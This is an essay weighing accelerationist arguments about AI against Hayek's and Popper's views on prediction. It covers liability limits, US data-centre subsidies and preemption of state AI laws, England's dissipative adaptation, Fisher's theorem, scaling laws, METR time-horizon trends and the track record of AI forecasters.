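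One difference is how much harm an accident can do. A bad van accident kills several people, and everyone else can then change the rules. Most AI products are no more dangerous than that, and a program that transcribes meetings is probably safer than a van. But a model that helped someone make and release an engineered virus could contribute to the deaths of millions. Van accidents are also common enough for insurers to estimate how many there will be next year, as Weaver's life insurer can with deaths. A new kind of model has no accident record, so its developer has to guess how often it will cause harm.

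The scale of job losses also matters. A shop that loses its customers to a better shop has no right to stop the competition, and the same seems true of a translator who loses work to AI. But if most workers lost work to AI within a few years, the comparison with everyday commerce would be less helpful, because the total loss would be out of the ordinary even though each loss was of an ordinary kind.

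Consent is less straightforward. Pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk from any particular van, but they can vote for people who set speed limits, and most of them use the roads and receive parcels. That is weak consent, but better than none. Outsiders can consent to AI in this way mainly through legislation. So a developer who asks governments not to legislate is asking outsiders to accept the risk and give up their say over its terms.

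A developer could also compensate the people it harms. This should appeal to followers of Hayek, because a company that has to pay for damage has a reason to estimate $p$ and $L$ itself, and no regulator has to do so. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of American business leaders, has called for AI liability rules. The trouble is that a company can't pay more than it has. If its assets are worth $A$, the average cost it faces is

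$$p \times \min(L, A)$$

If a company worth $10 billion releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. The expected cost to the company is only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if an insurer were willing to guess the probability $p$. Liability therefore works well only for harms that resemble van accidents.

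Andreessen accuses unelected experts of "playing God with everyone else's lives" while insulated from the consequences. A company is partly insulated too, because bankruptcy limits its losses. Most AI developers can still ask to be left alone, subject to the laws that apply to everyone else. The argument from imposed risk applies to the few whose models might cause damage they could never pay for.

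### More than liberty

Accelerationists often ask for more than to be left alone. Andreessen calls for "conscious and deliberate propulsion", which resembles a phrase Hayek used in the lecture for something he opposed, the replacement of spontaneous processes by "conscious human control". Propulsion isn't the same as control, since people can speed up a technology without directing it, but they should have some idea of what lies ahead.

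Andreessen's attack on "any" deceleration of AI would also cover a company's decision to slow down its own work, which someone who only wanted to be left alone would not object to. Although he lists central planning among his enemies, he says "Nixon was right" to call in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000. That endorses a president's choice of how many power stations a country should have 27 years ahead, though Andreessen may mean mostly that regulators should have allowed the plants.

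The US government has promoted AI since January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's policy on it. On 23 July 2025 he signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The order calls for "bold, large-scale industrial plans", including plans for AI data centres (buildings of computers that train and run AI models) and their power supply. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to start a programme of financial support, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy what a project produces, but it doesn't give a total sum. It also offers federal land, including sites on military bases, and faster environmental reviews.

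Data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power qualify for this support. The factories and power projects that supply them qualify if their sponsors commit at least $500 million. Smaller suppliers can qualify if they protect national security or if one of four cabinet secretaries chooses them.

In November 2025, the government started the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) reported in July 2026 that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects. By October there were 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes the latest awards, which include money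 for a computer simulation of a fusion device and for AI that could cut the design time for some chips from months to minutes.

Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft included about $467.8 million for work related to the mission.

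The government has also tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025 (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

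In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Republican leader in Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill. The bill, which died in the senate, would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

None of the main attempts to override state laws was a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the main House bill may end up overriding only state laws weaker than the federal law.

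### Is this planning?

None of this is central planning in Hayek's full sense, in which one authority directs the whole economy, because American companies still decide which models to build and what to charge for them. But the full-employment policies that Hayek attacked in 1974 weren't central planning either, and a government can overrate what it knows about AI without planning everything else.

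Financial support for data centres comes closest to what Hayek criticised. Officials who offer a loan or a site have to judge that a data centre is a better use of the money or land than the alternatives. Prices would normally guide that decision, but the support changes them. A loan programme needn't cause inflation, but a data centre that makes a profit only with federal help is as vulnerable as the jobs he thought inflationary spending had created.

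Defenders of the policy could say the government is only preparing the ground, like Hayek's gardener. This defence is plausible for power lines, which can serve many kinds of customers, but less so for support that goes only to data centres and their suppliers.

The Genesis Mission is harder to classify. Much of it is ordinary public funding of science, which Andreessen says markets generate the wealth to pay for, and many of its projects use AI without making AI itself advance faster. But one of its goals is to double the productivity and impact of American research and development. Officials can aim for that without being sure of reaching it, but to know whether they had, they would need a measure of research productivity. Hayek complained that people in this position tend to measure what they can and forget the rest.

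Supporters of overriding state laws say this would free companies, and to some extent it would. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a Washington panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for small businesses. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill, who called the states "laboratories of democracy". Fiefia's argument is the more Hayekian of the two. If nobody knows which AI rules work, fifty legislatures can try different ones and compare the results. But companies can't ignore a bad law as freely as customers can ignore a bad product, and a developer that sells nationwide may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

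The CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. According to Broadband Breakfast, the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate puts an exact-looking number on the effect of one legal change on a whole economy over about a decade, which is much closer to the pretence of knowledge than anything a founder needs to believe to start a company.

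Accelerationists aren't responsible for everything the government does. Farrell's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right* mentions that Andreessen's firm announced its support for Trump in the 2024 campaign, but that doesn't show the firm wanted each of these measures. Someone who thinks AI should develop as fast as the market takes it could oppose the loans for data centres.

### Plans to remake society

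Twice in the lecture, Hayek warned against the hope of shaping society "entirely to our liking". Some people who finance AI write as if they had that hope. Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy use to the American level and then increase it a thousandfold. He also wants to push as many prices as possible down to almost nothing, and calls technologists "conquerors". Hayek thought that success in the physical sciences gave people an exuberant feeling of power, which tempted them to try to control human society as well as nature.

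But the word "entirely" matters, because Hayek was warning against control over the details, and Andreessen leaves most of those to markets. He says abundance would give people more freedom to choose how to live, including their religion and politics. His goals are very large, but they describe a general kind of society without assigning anyone a place in it. The council that Grimes wanted to put in charge of AI policy comes closer to what Hayek feared.

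The investor Balaji Srinivasan, whom Andreessen once hired, has a more explicitly political plan. He wants people to form "start-up societies" online around a shared moral idea. These societies could eventually win diplomatic recognition and change the world's political order. People would join by choice and could leave, so the plan doesn't look coercive.

Farrell's American Affairs essay gives a reason to doubt that voluntary beginnings are enough. Ross Ulbricht ran Silk Road, an online drug market, and believed that competition would keep such markets peaceful without any help from the state. Within months of saying so, he tried to pay for the murder of a vendor who threatened to expose other vendors. Farrell thinks probably nobody died, but he concludes that free markets need a state that is both powerful and constrained. A founder who escapes the state may also escape the rules that stop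 him from coercing other people.

### Permitting and promoting

Permitting AI development means letting people do it, within whatever laws protect others from harm. Promoting it means giving it money, land or legal privileges that other activities don't get, because one expects the result to be good. Promotion therefore needs a forecast, whereas a presumption in favour of liberty can be enough to defend permission. The symmetry argument applies to promotion and to anyone who defends permission by promising a good outcome, but not to someone who makes no promise. A government that restricts AI because it is sure of a bad outcome also needs a forecast.

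It can be hard to tell whether a measure leaves AI companies alone or favours them, because much depends on the rules for everyone else. A government that overrides a state law written specially for AI may only be restoring the freedom that other industries have. Exempting AI companies from the liability that every other business faces would be a subsidy, even though the government spent nothing. A faster environmental review for data centres alone is also a privilege, because reviews burden any builder. The bill now under revision in the House would keep state laws that apply to businesses in general.

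A consistent advocate of permission would probably oppose both the Utah bill and federal loans for data centres, and the symmetry argument gives no reason to think that position is wrong. The risk that a few very capable models pose to outsiders might still be a reason to support the Utah bill, but that depends on how large the risk is and whether publishing safety plans would reduce it.

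## Do evolution and market theory show that acceleration ends well?

An accelerationist can answer the symmetry argument by claiming to know only a pattern, drawn from theories of evolution and markets. The pattern needn't be detailed, just as Darwin's theory describes how species evolve but couldn't have been used to predict the giraffe.

Verdon's version of this reply, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts with physics. He argues that matter is more likely to exist if it captures energy and turns it into heat, and he treats life as an example. He adds that populations adapt faster when their members vary more, and that selection favours intelligence because it helps organisms find resources. He concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and cleverer civilisations. The claims about heat and variation draw on real scientific results, but he applies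 them more broadly than is justified.

### Dissipative adaptation

The American physicist Jeremy England studies matter that is continually driven by an outside source of energy while its surroundings absorb heat, such as a pond of chemicals struck by lightning. He calls his idea dissipative adaptation. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) summarises it as the claim that the states most likely to appear and last tend to be those that have absorbed an unusual amount of work and then released it as heat.

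Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, compare two states, A and B, that such a system might reach in a given time. They derive an approximate equation for how much more likely A is than B:

$$\ln\frac{P_A}{P_B} = \Delta\ln\Omega + \ln\frac{R_A}{R_B} + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi$$

Here $\Omega$ is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the state, so disordered states have an advantage. $R$ is the probability of returning to the starting state, which matters because a state that is easy to return from usually has low barriers around it and so is easy to reach. $\Psi$ is the average heat released on the way to the state, relative to the temperature of the surroundings, and $\Phi$ corrects for how much that heat varies. If A and B are equal in $\Omega$ and $R$, the system is more likely to end up in the one whose formation reliably releases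 more heat.

Their simplest example is a particle that can hop left or right over barriers of equal height. An outside force then raises and lowers the left-hand state and its barrier together, so that hopping back to the middle is equally hard from either side. The particle now hops left more often because the left barrier is sometimes low. It releases heat when it hops left at those moments, but hops to the right release none. If the barrier is ten times the thermal energy of the surroundings, hops to the left are, by their formula, about 27 times as frequent on average as hops to the right.

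They chose this example so that only the heat would differ. They write that, in general, heat and lasting change only sometimes go together, and that a system can release a lot of heat in "futile cycles" that return it to its starting state.

Verdon turns this result into the claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. He is right about the exponential, since one extra unit of $\Psi$ multiplies the odds by about 2.7 if nothing else changes. But other factors usually change too, and disorder or high barriers can outweigh the heat. England himself wrote in 2015 that dissipative adaptation should seem "too simple an idea to be true", because the reality is more complicated than his account of it. A commenter quotes the passage under the LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*.

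The post accepts England's derivation but argues that it predicts very little about life. The Earth turns sunlight into heat whether or not anything lives on it. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth and has no life. Someone would need to know a planet's chemistry in detail to work out whether life would appear there, and learning that chemistry would be most of the work even without the equation. In Scheall's terms, physicists have a data problem even if the theory is complete.

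Even the direction of Verdon's claim is doubtful. England's result concerns how a state came about, which doesn't settle how much energy it will use afterwards. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) cites a case in which the resulting states absorbed less work than earlier ones. According to *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review of the machinery inside cells, natural selection should favour molecular machines that use dissipation well or avoid it. A cell that wastes less of its food as heat has more left for making new cells.

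Verdon also calls evolution a special case of this principle, and the physicists partly support him. Perunov and his colleagues argue that the Darwinian and thermodynamic accounts coincide for things that copy themselves. But they suggest that the principle may also cover sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes. If a hurricane can be "well-adapted" in this sense, we learn little about whether we would want to live in the future from a forecast that it will contain well-adapted things.

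### Fitness and welfare

For his claim about variety, Verdon uses the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Biologists measure an individual's fitness, $w$, by how many surviving offspring it leaves. In the simplest case, offspring are exact copies of a single parent and each type's fitness stays constant. The average fitness $\bar w$ then changes from one generation to the next by

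$$\Delta \bar w = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(w)}{\bar w}$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(w)$, the variance, measures how far individuals differ from the average. Suppose that half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average should rise by a half. It does: every hundred individuals of each type leave 100 slow breeders and 300 fast ones, and the new average is 2.5.

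Verdon infers that societies should keep a lot of variety to stay adaptable. The analogy is reasonable, but selection also uses up variety. In the example, the fast breeders take over and the average approaches 3, then stops rising unless a new type appears. The formula has no term for where new types come from. Fisher also recognised that a worsening environment, including stronger competitors, could cancel the gains.

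The formula also leaves out how well anyone's life goes. Suppose the slow breeders have good lives, scored 8 out of 10, and the fast breeders are crowded and hungry and score 4.

| Generation | Share of fast breeders | Average fitness | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 90% | 2.8 | 4.4 |

Fitness rises in each generation, as the theorem requires, and welfare falls. The scores are invented, and with different scores welfare could rise too. But something like this happens to chickens. They are the most numerous birds on Earth because people breed them for food, and most live short lives in crowded sheds.

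The *Notes* apply the idea to companies and states, which Verdon calls "meta-organisms". A company's fitness might be how fast it grows or how many others copy it. Many companies grow by selling people things they are glad to have, but a cigarette company can grow while harming its customers. To conclude that people will be better off because companies will become fitter, we need a further claim about what makes companies grow, and Fisher's theorem doesn't provide one.

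The theorem also assumes that a type with low fitness leaves few descendants without affecting the other types. So the case for variety is strongest where failures do little harm to others.

### Intelligence and the "will of the universe"

Verdon next claims that selection will favour higher forms of intelligence because they are better at finding resources. Intelligence helps some animals, but it also needs a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight and uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. Bacteria have thrived without brains for more than three billion years. Biology supports the claim that selection favours intelligence where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but that doesn't establish how often they do.

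The claim is more plausible for companies and countries competing over AI, because a smarter system may bring them a lot of money or military power. But the winners of that competition may not be good for people. The LessWrong post points out that humans may not be the best possible self-replicators, and that the best one might be a machine that fills the world with something worthless.

The "will of the universe" argument also has a problem in its physics. England's equation applies to a system that is continually driven from outside. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it, so the equation doesn't apply to the universe as a whole. And if we judge futures by how much entropy (roughly, disorder) they create, life contributes very little. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* finds that throwing a mass of nutrients into a black hole left by a dead star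 always produces far more entropy than feeding it to bacteria, however long the bacteria keep dividing.

Even if the universe did favour larger civilisations, we would still need a reason to help them grow. A reader commenting under the *Notes* imagines a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. Nobody would accept this, although the doctor is right that living things die and others feed on them. A defender could reply that selection also produced our values, and that in the long run only values that help their holders grow will survive. That is another forecast, and even if it came true, the surviving values could be bad.

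### Mechanism or trend

In his 1964 essay on complex phenomena, Hayek took Darwin's theory to describe a mechanism in which things copy themselves with variations they can pass on, and those better able to survive leave more copies. Over time, this produces a great variety of structures adapted to their environment and to one another. The theory permits many courses of events but rules out others. For example, Hayek thought we should regard it as refuted if horses suddenly began to have foals with wings, or if cutting off a paw in generation after generation of dogs produced puppies without that paw.

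Hayek then warned against the common mistake of equating the theory of evolution with the story of how particular species turned into others on Earth, which he regarded as an application of the theory to one set of events. He blamed this mistake for most misapplications of evolution in the social sciences and for abuses of it in ethics. If the theory only describes a mechanism, a person can accept all of it without believing that history has a direction.

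Verdon's long-range forecasts depend on treating a mechanism as a trend. Natural selection explains why living things fit their surroundings, whatever those are, so it could produce cleverer animals in one place and blind cave fish in another.

Hayek's later work is more useful to accelerationists. He came to believe that traditions such as property and contract spread because groups that followed them did better than others, often without anyone understanding why. Perote-Peña (2025), in *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science*, argues that newer evidence from biology, psychology and anthropology makes this theory look almost prophetic. Some critics accuse Hayek of inferring that what evolution has produced is good. Doleček (2014), in *Struktura evoluční teorie F. A. Hayeka*, a Czech study of his evolutionary thinking, concedes that many of his remarks can be read this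 way but thinks his main aim was to describe. Even a generous reading supports only traditions that have survived a long test. Very capable AI has had no such test, and a follower of Hayek might reasonably worry about its effects on property and contract.

Popper attacked the belief in a destination more directly. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against "historicism", the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. He distinguished trends from laws. A law holds wherever its conditions do, but a trend depends on circumstances that may change, so a trend that has lasted for centuries can end within a decade. Evolution on Earth has happened only once, so we can't check a supposed law of its direction against other cases.

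He also gave a short argument that doesn't depend on the details of any theory:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history by scientific methods.

There is a good reason to accept the second premise, even though it sounds too strong. Anyone who could work out today exactly what scientists will discover in thirty years would already have made the discovery. Popper thought that a calculating machine could not predict its own results either. The argument applies well to AI, since much of what people hope and fear from it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

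An accelerationist can reply that we often predict progress without predicting its content. For decades, engineers correctly expected computer chips to get cheaper without knowing which inventions would make this possible. This limits Popper's argument and supports predictions that AI will keep getting better at some task. It gives little support to the claim that people will be better off as a result, because that depends on what the discoveries are and what people do with them.

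Popper and Hayek both accepted that economists could predict that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. An accelerationist would therefore do better to rely on market theory than on claims about the fate of the universe.

### Do the market's conditions hold?

The market pattern Hayek describes needs a fairly large number of participants and prices that carry the relevant information. Only part of the AI industry meets the first condition. Many people use AI, and many companies sell products that run on other companies' models, though only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models. Competition among them may keep prices low enough for customers to get much of the benefit. But a few executives decide what the next model will do and when to release it, so these decisions draw on the knowledge of far fewer people than the price of tin does.

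Prices are a bigger problem. In the one-market example, buyers want $a - bp$ units at price $p$ and sellers offer $c + dp$. Now add two effects on people who neither buy nor sell. Each unit costs them $h$ in harm and brings them $e$ in benefit. If we count everyone's gains and losses equally, the market produces too much by

$$\frac{bd\,(h - e)}{b + d}$$

When $h$ is greater than $e$, there is too much of the product. When $e$ is greater, this number is negative and there is too little.

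Accelerationists could also use this formula. People learn from new models without paying for them, and a cure that AI helps to find may save people who have never heard of the company involved. If such benefits are larger than the harms to fraud victims and others outside the sale, the market develops AI too slowly and the government should promote it. If the harms are larger, the market develops AI too quickly. Economic theory supplies the formula, but whether the market is too slow or too fast depends on $h$ and $e$, and neither appears in the price of a chatbot subscription.

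For most AI products, both numbers are probably small and the market price is a decent guide. The price is a poor guide for the few models that could contribute to a catastrophe, because $h$ for those models is an average over many harmless uses and perhaps one terrible one.

Market prices can't spread a fact that nobody knows. The price of tin rises after a mine fails because somebody knows about the failure, but nobody knows how likely the next AI model is to cause a disaster. Some of what people do know won't reach the price either. Engineers who see a model fail in testing may have useful information about its risks, but their employer has a reason not to publicize it. An investor who finds out may sell the company's shares, which lowers their price, but only by as much as shareholders expect to lose.

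Regulators don't know $h$ and $e$ either, but an accelerationist can't claim to have learned the right speed from the market.

Lewis and Lewin (2015), reviewing a volume of Hayek's collected essays, stress that in his view prices coordinate people's plans only with the help of formal and informal social rules. A price for wheat is useful partly because buyer and seller agree on who owns the wheat and what happens if it is rotten. The corresponding rules for AI are unsettled, including who pays when a system acting for a customer damages someone else's property. Courts and customs usually settle such rules over years of disputes. If AI changes faster than courts and customs can, speeding it up may weaken one of the conditions on which the market pattern depends.

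### What a pattern prediction about AI could say

Evolution and economics do support some predictions about AI, as long as they come with conditions.

Selection operates on AI products, because developers drop models that people don't use and imitate those that they do, so we can predict that AI products will come to fit whatever the people choosing them reward. Models will probably become more accurate if customers reward accuracy and can recognise it, or more flattering if customers prefer flattery. We can't tell from this prediction which one customers will prefer, but we can test it. If products that customers disliked and could easily leave kept growing for years, that would be evidence against it.

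We can predict that if several companies sell similar models and customers can switch easily, customers will get most of the gains from falling costs. If the companies merge, or customers get stuck with one supplier, the companies will keep more of those gains. We can also predict that companies that don't pay for harm to outsiders will spend less on preventing it than the outsiders would want.

We can call an outcome "beneficial" in such a prediction if we say for whom and under what conditions. For example, we can reasonably predict that AI transcription will benefit its buyers if they can judge its quality and stop paying when they like. An economist needn't know what they use it for, because they decide for themselves whether it is worth the money. Much ordinary optimism about AI consists of predictions like this, and Hayek's argument gives no reason to abandon it.

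The claim "Faster AI development will benefit humanity" is harder to repair. An accelerationist could add "as long as the benefits to outsiders exceed the harms", but that makes the prediction almost true by definition. It would rule out almost nothing, so it would score near 0 on Scheall's scale. The condition must be one we can check before we know the outcome, such as "if developers carry enough insurance to pay for the damage their models might do".

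## How well has anyone predicted the course of AI?

The symmetry argument assumes that people can predict only the general pattern of AI's effects. A forecasting method that worked would refute this assumption. AI researchers can predict some measures of a model's performance to within a few per cent before anyone has trained it. But the accelerationists' promises are about how AI will affect people, and forecasts of those effects have been much less accurate.

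### Scaling laws and Hayek's computers

A language model learns by trying to predict the next word in a vast quantity of text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts, averaged over all the words. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, trained many models of different sizes. They found that if developers make the best use of an amount of computing power $C$, the loss is roughly

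$$L \approx \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $C_0$ is a constant estimated from the data. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11%. The formula is one of the scaling laws whose importance for society Cowen doubted.

The first scaling laws contained a mistake. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They trained a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's largest on much more text, with about the same computing power, and it did better. But the general method still worked. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

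Hayek did not expect anything like this. In his 1964 essay on complex phenomena, he imagined that computers were natural objects, found in large numbers, whose behavior people wanted to predict. He thought we would never succeed without knowing the theory behind their design, and that no amount of statistics about their inputs and outputs would bring us any closer.

Language models are much like the computers Hayek imagined. Their developers know the hardware and the training procedure but understand little of the structure that training produces inside the model. Scaling laws are statistics about inputs and outputs, and they have brought people a good deal closer to predicting how models will perform, so Hayek's remark that such statistics would bring us no closer was too strong.

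Hayek was right about particular behaviour, though. A scaling law lets an engineer predict how much a model's loss will fall, but not what the model will then be able to do. OpenAI reported on one test in which a model must judge whether a bet was a sensible decision, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the earlier trends would have predicted GPT-4's loss correctly but its answers on this test wrongly. Weaver's billiard table suggests a reason, which is that an average over billions of words can behave regularly even when nobody can predict any single word.

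### Task horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, tries to measure something closer to usefulness. Its researchers give models software and reasoning tasks that skilled people have also done, and record how long the people took. Models nearly always succeed at the shortest tasks and usually fail at the longest. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

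$$P(T) = \frac{1}{1 + (T/h)^k}$$

Here $T$ is the time a person needs for a task, $P(T)$ is the model's chance of completing it, and $k$ controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" $h$ is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that AI models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, had doubled about every seven months for six years. In January, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time had been 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

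A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from the 12-hour starting point. At the faster rate, AI would complete year-long software tasks half the time by late 2027, and at the slower rate by early 2030. The starting point is also uncertain, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved so many of the hardest tasks that METR's interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, which adds eleven months of uncertainty to the forecast at the faster rate and two years at the slower one.

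METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28–47%. He couldn't test whether METR's better programmers did the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time too.

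A steady doubling time also needn't mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that we have no scale for AI capability on which equal steps mean equal improvements, as they do on a thermometer. This is close to Cowen's complaint about calling something "3x smarter". Even a correct forecast that the horizon will double in four months therefore doesn't show that AI will be twice as capable by then.

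The choice of a 50% success rate also matters. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it doesn't measure reliability. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* when the model came out. Putting both into the formula above gives a $k$ of about 0.8 and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. This extends the curve further than anyone has checked it. Still, an employer who needs work done right 99 times in 100 would get a very different impression from half a minute than from 2 hours 17 minutes.

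### From tests to real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have answers that a computer can mark. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences that METR acknowledged: the tasks don't involve working with others, rarely have limited resources, and seldom penalize mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will bring abundance or disaster. He is right about that, but we can learn something from it about software.

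Better evidence now comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) complete real research tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

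OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on work that takes a few hours, but METR's tests had already given a horizon of 12 hours for a model released in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the comparison at an 80% success rate. He calculates that, at that rate, AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one.

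Naam is probably right about the size of the gap, but its growth is harder to judge. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may change the tasks they give agents as the agents improve. If researchers hand over harder problems each month, the measured success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

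METR has tried to close the gap by testing judgement. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on checkable tasks is still exponential, but that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The research institute Epoch AI found a similar division in its own data. Progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models by rewarding correct ones.

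METR's trend is therefore a real regularity in one kind of work. In Popper's sense it is a trend and not a law, because it depends on companies spending ever more on computing power. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares it with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, which held for more than 50 years. Chip companies planned their research around Moore's law, and AI companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of continuing METR's trend. The trend thus depends partly on investors' belief in it. If they lose confidence, the forecast could fail even if no one has found a technical limit.

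### The forecasters' record

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions. Three years later it checked their forecasts. On four questions about AI, covering mathematics, general knowledge, reading and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. An AI won gold at the Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

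The Institute found the same kind of mistake in biology. Most of the experts it asked thought AI would not match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. When researchers ran the test, a model released in April 2025 already matched the team.

These errors all go in one direction, with AI advancing sooner than experts predicted, but users of the forecasting site Metaculus have pushed back their date for general AI. Their median date for the first such system was about 2031 at the start of 2025 and October 2032 by July 2026, even though AI passed tests well ahead of schedule in those eighteen months. The dates alone don't show whether the forecasters improved by learning that a system can win a medal at mathematics without being able to do an ordinary office job, or were just slow to react.

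People who expected fast progress have a mixed record too. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within about three years. Commenters on tdo's post checked it that August. The scenario predicted that the top score on a leading programming benchmark would reach 85% by the end of the month, but the best score was 75%. It also predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Few forecasters publish a scenario specific enough to check this way, and fewer grade their own, as the group did with its predictions for 2025. It found that the numerical measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted speed, though most of the events it described were on schedule.

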